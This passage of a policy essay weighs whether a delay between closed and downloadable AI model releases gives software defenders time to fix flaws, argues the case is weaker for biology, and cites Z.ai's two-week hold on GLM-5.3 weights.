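The other reading is that defenders need the few months between the release of a closed model and that of a comparable model anyone can download. The Decoder reported the UK institute's warning that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. Software makers with early access to the closed model can find and fix flaws before others can use a downloaded model to find them. F5 likewise used its delay in reporting a theft to find and fix flaws.

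I find the second reading more convincing for software, provided that defenders get access during the delay, because six months is enough to repair many programs. It is much less convincing for biology, where developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than three months. A developer worried about biological weapons would do better to filter the training data than to rely on a delay.

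The case for withholding a particular model weakens quickly, so a decision to withhold should expire after a few months unless somebody renews it with fresh evidence. Developers of open models can also delay release, though usually for less time. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to finish safety tests and security work. Two weeks is enough time to warn a few software makers, but not enough for most hospitals to install a fix.
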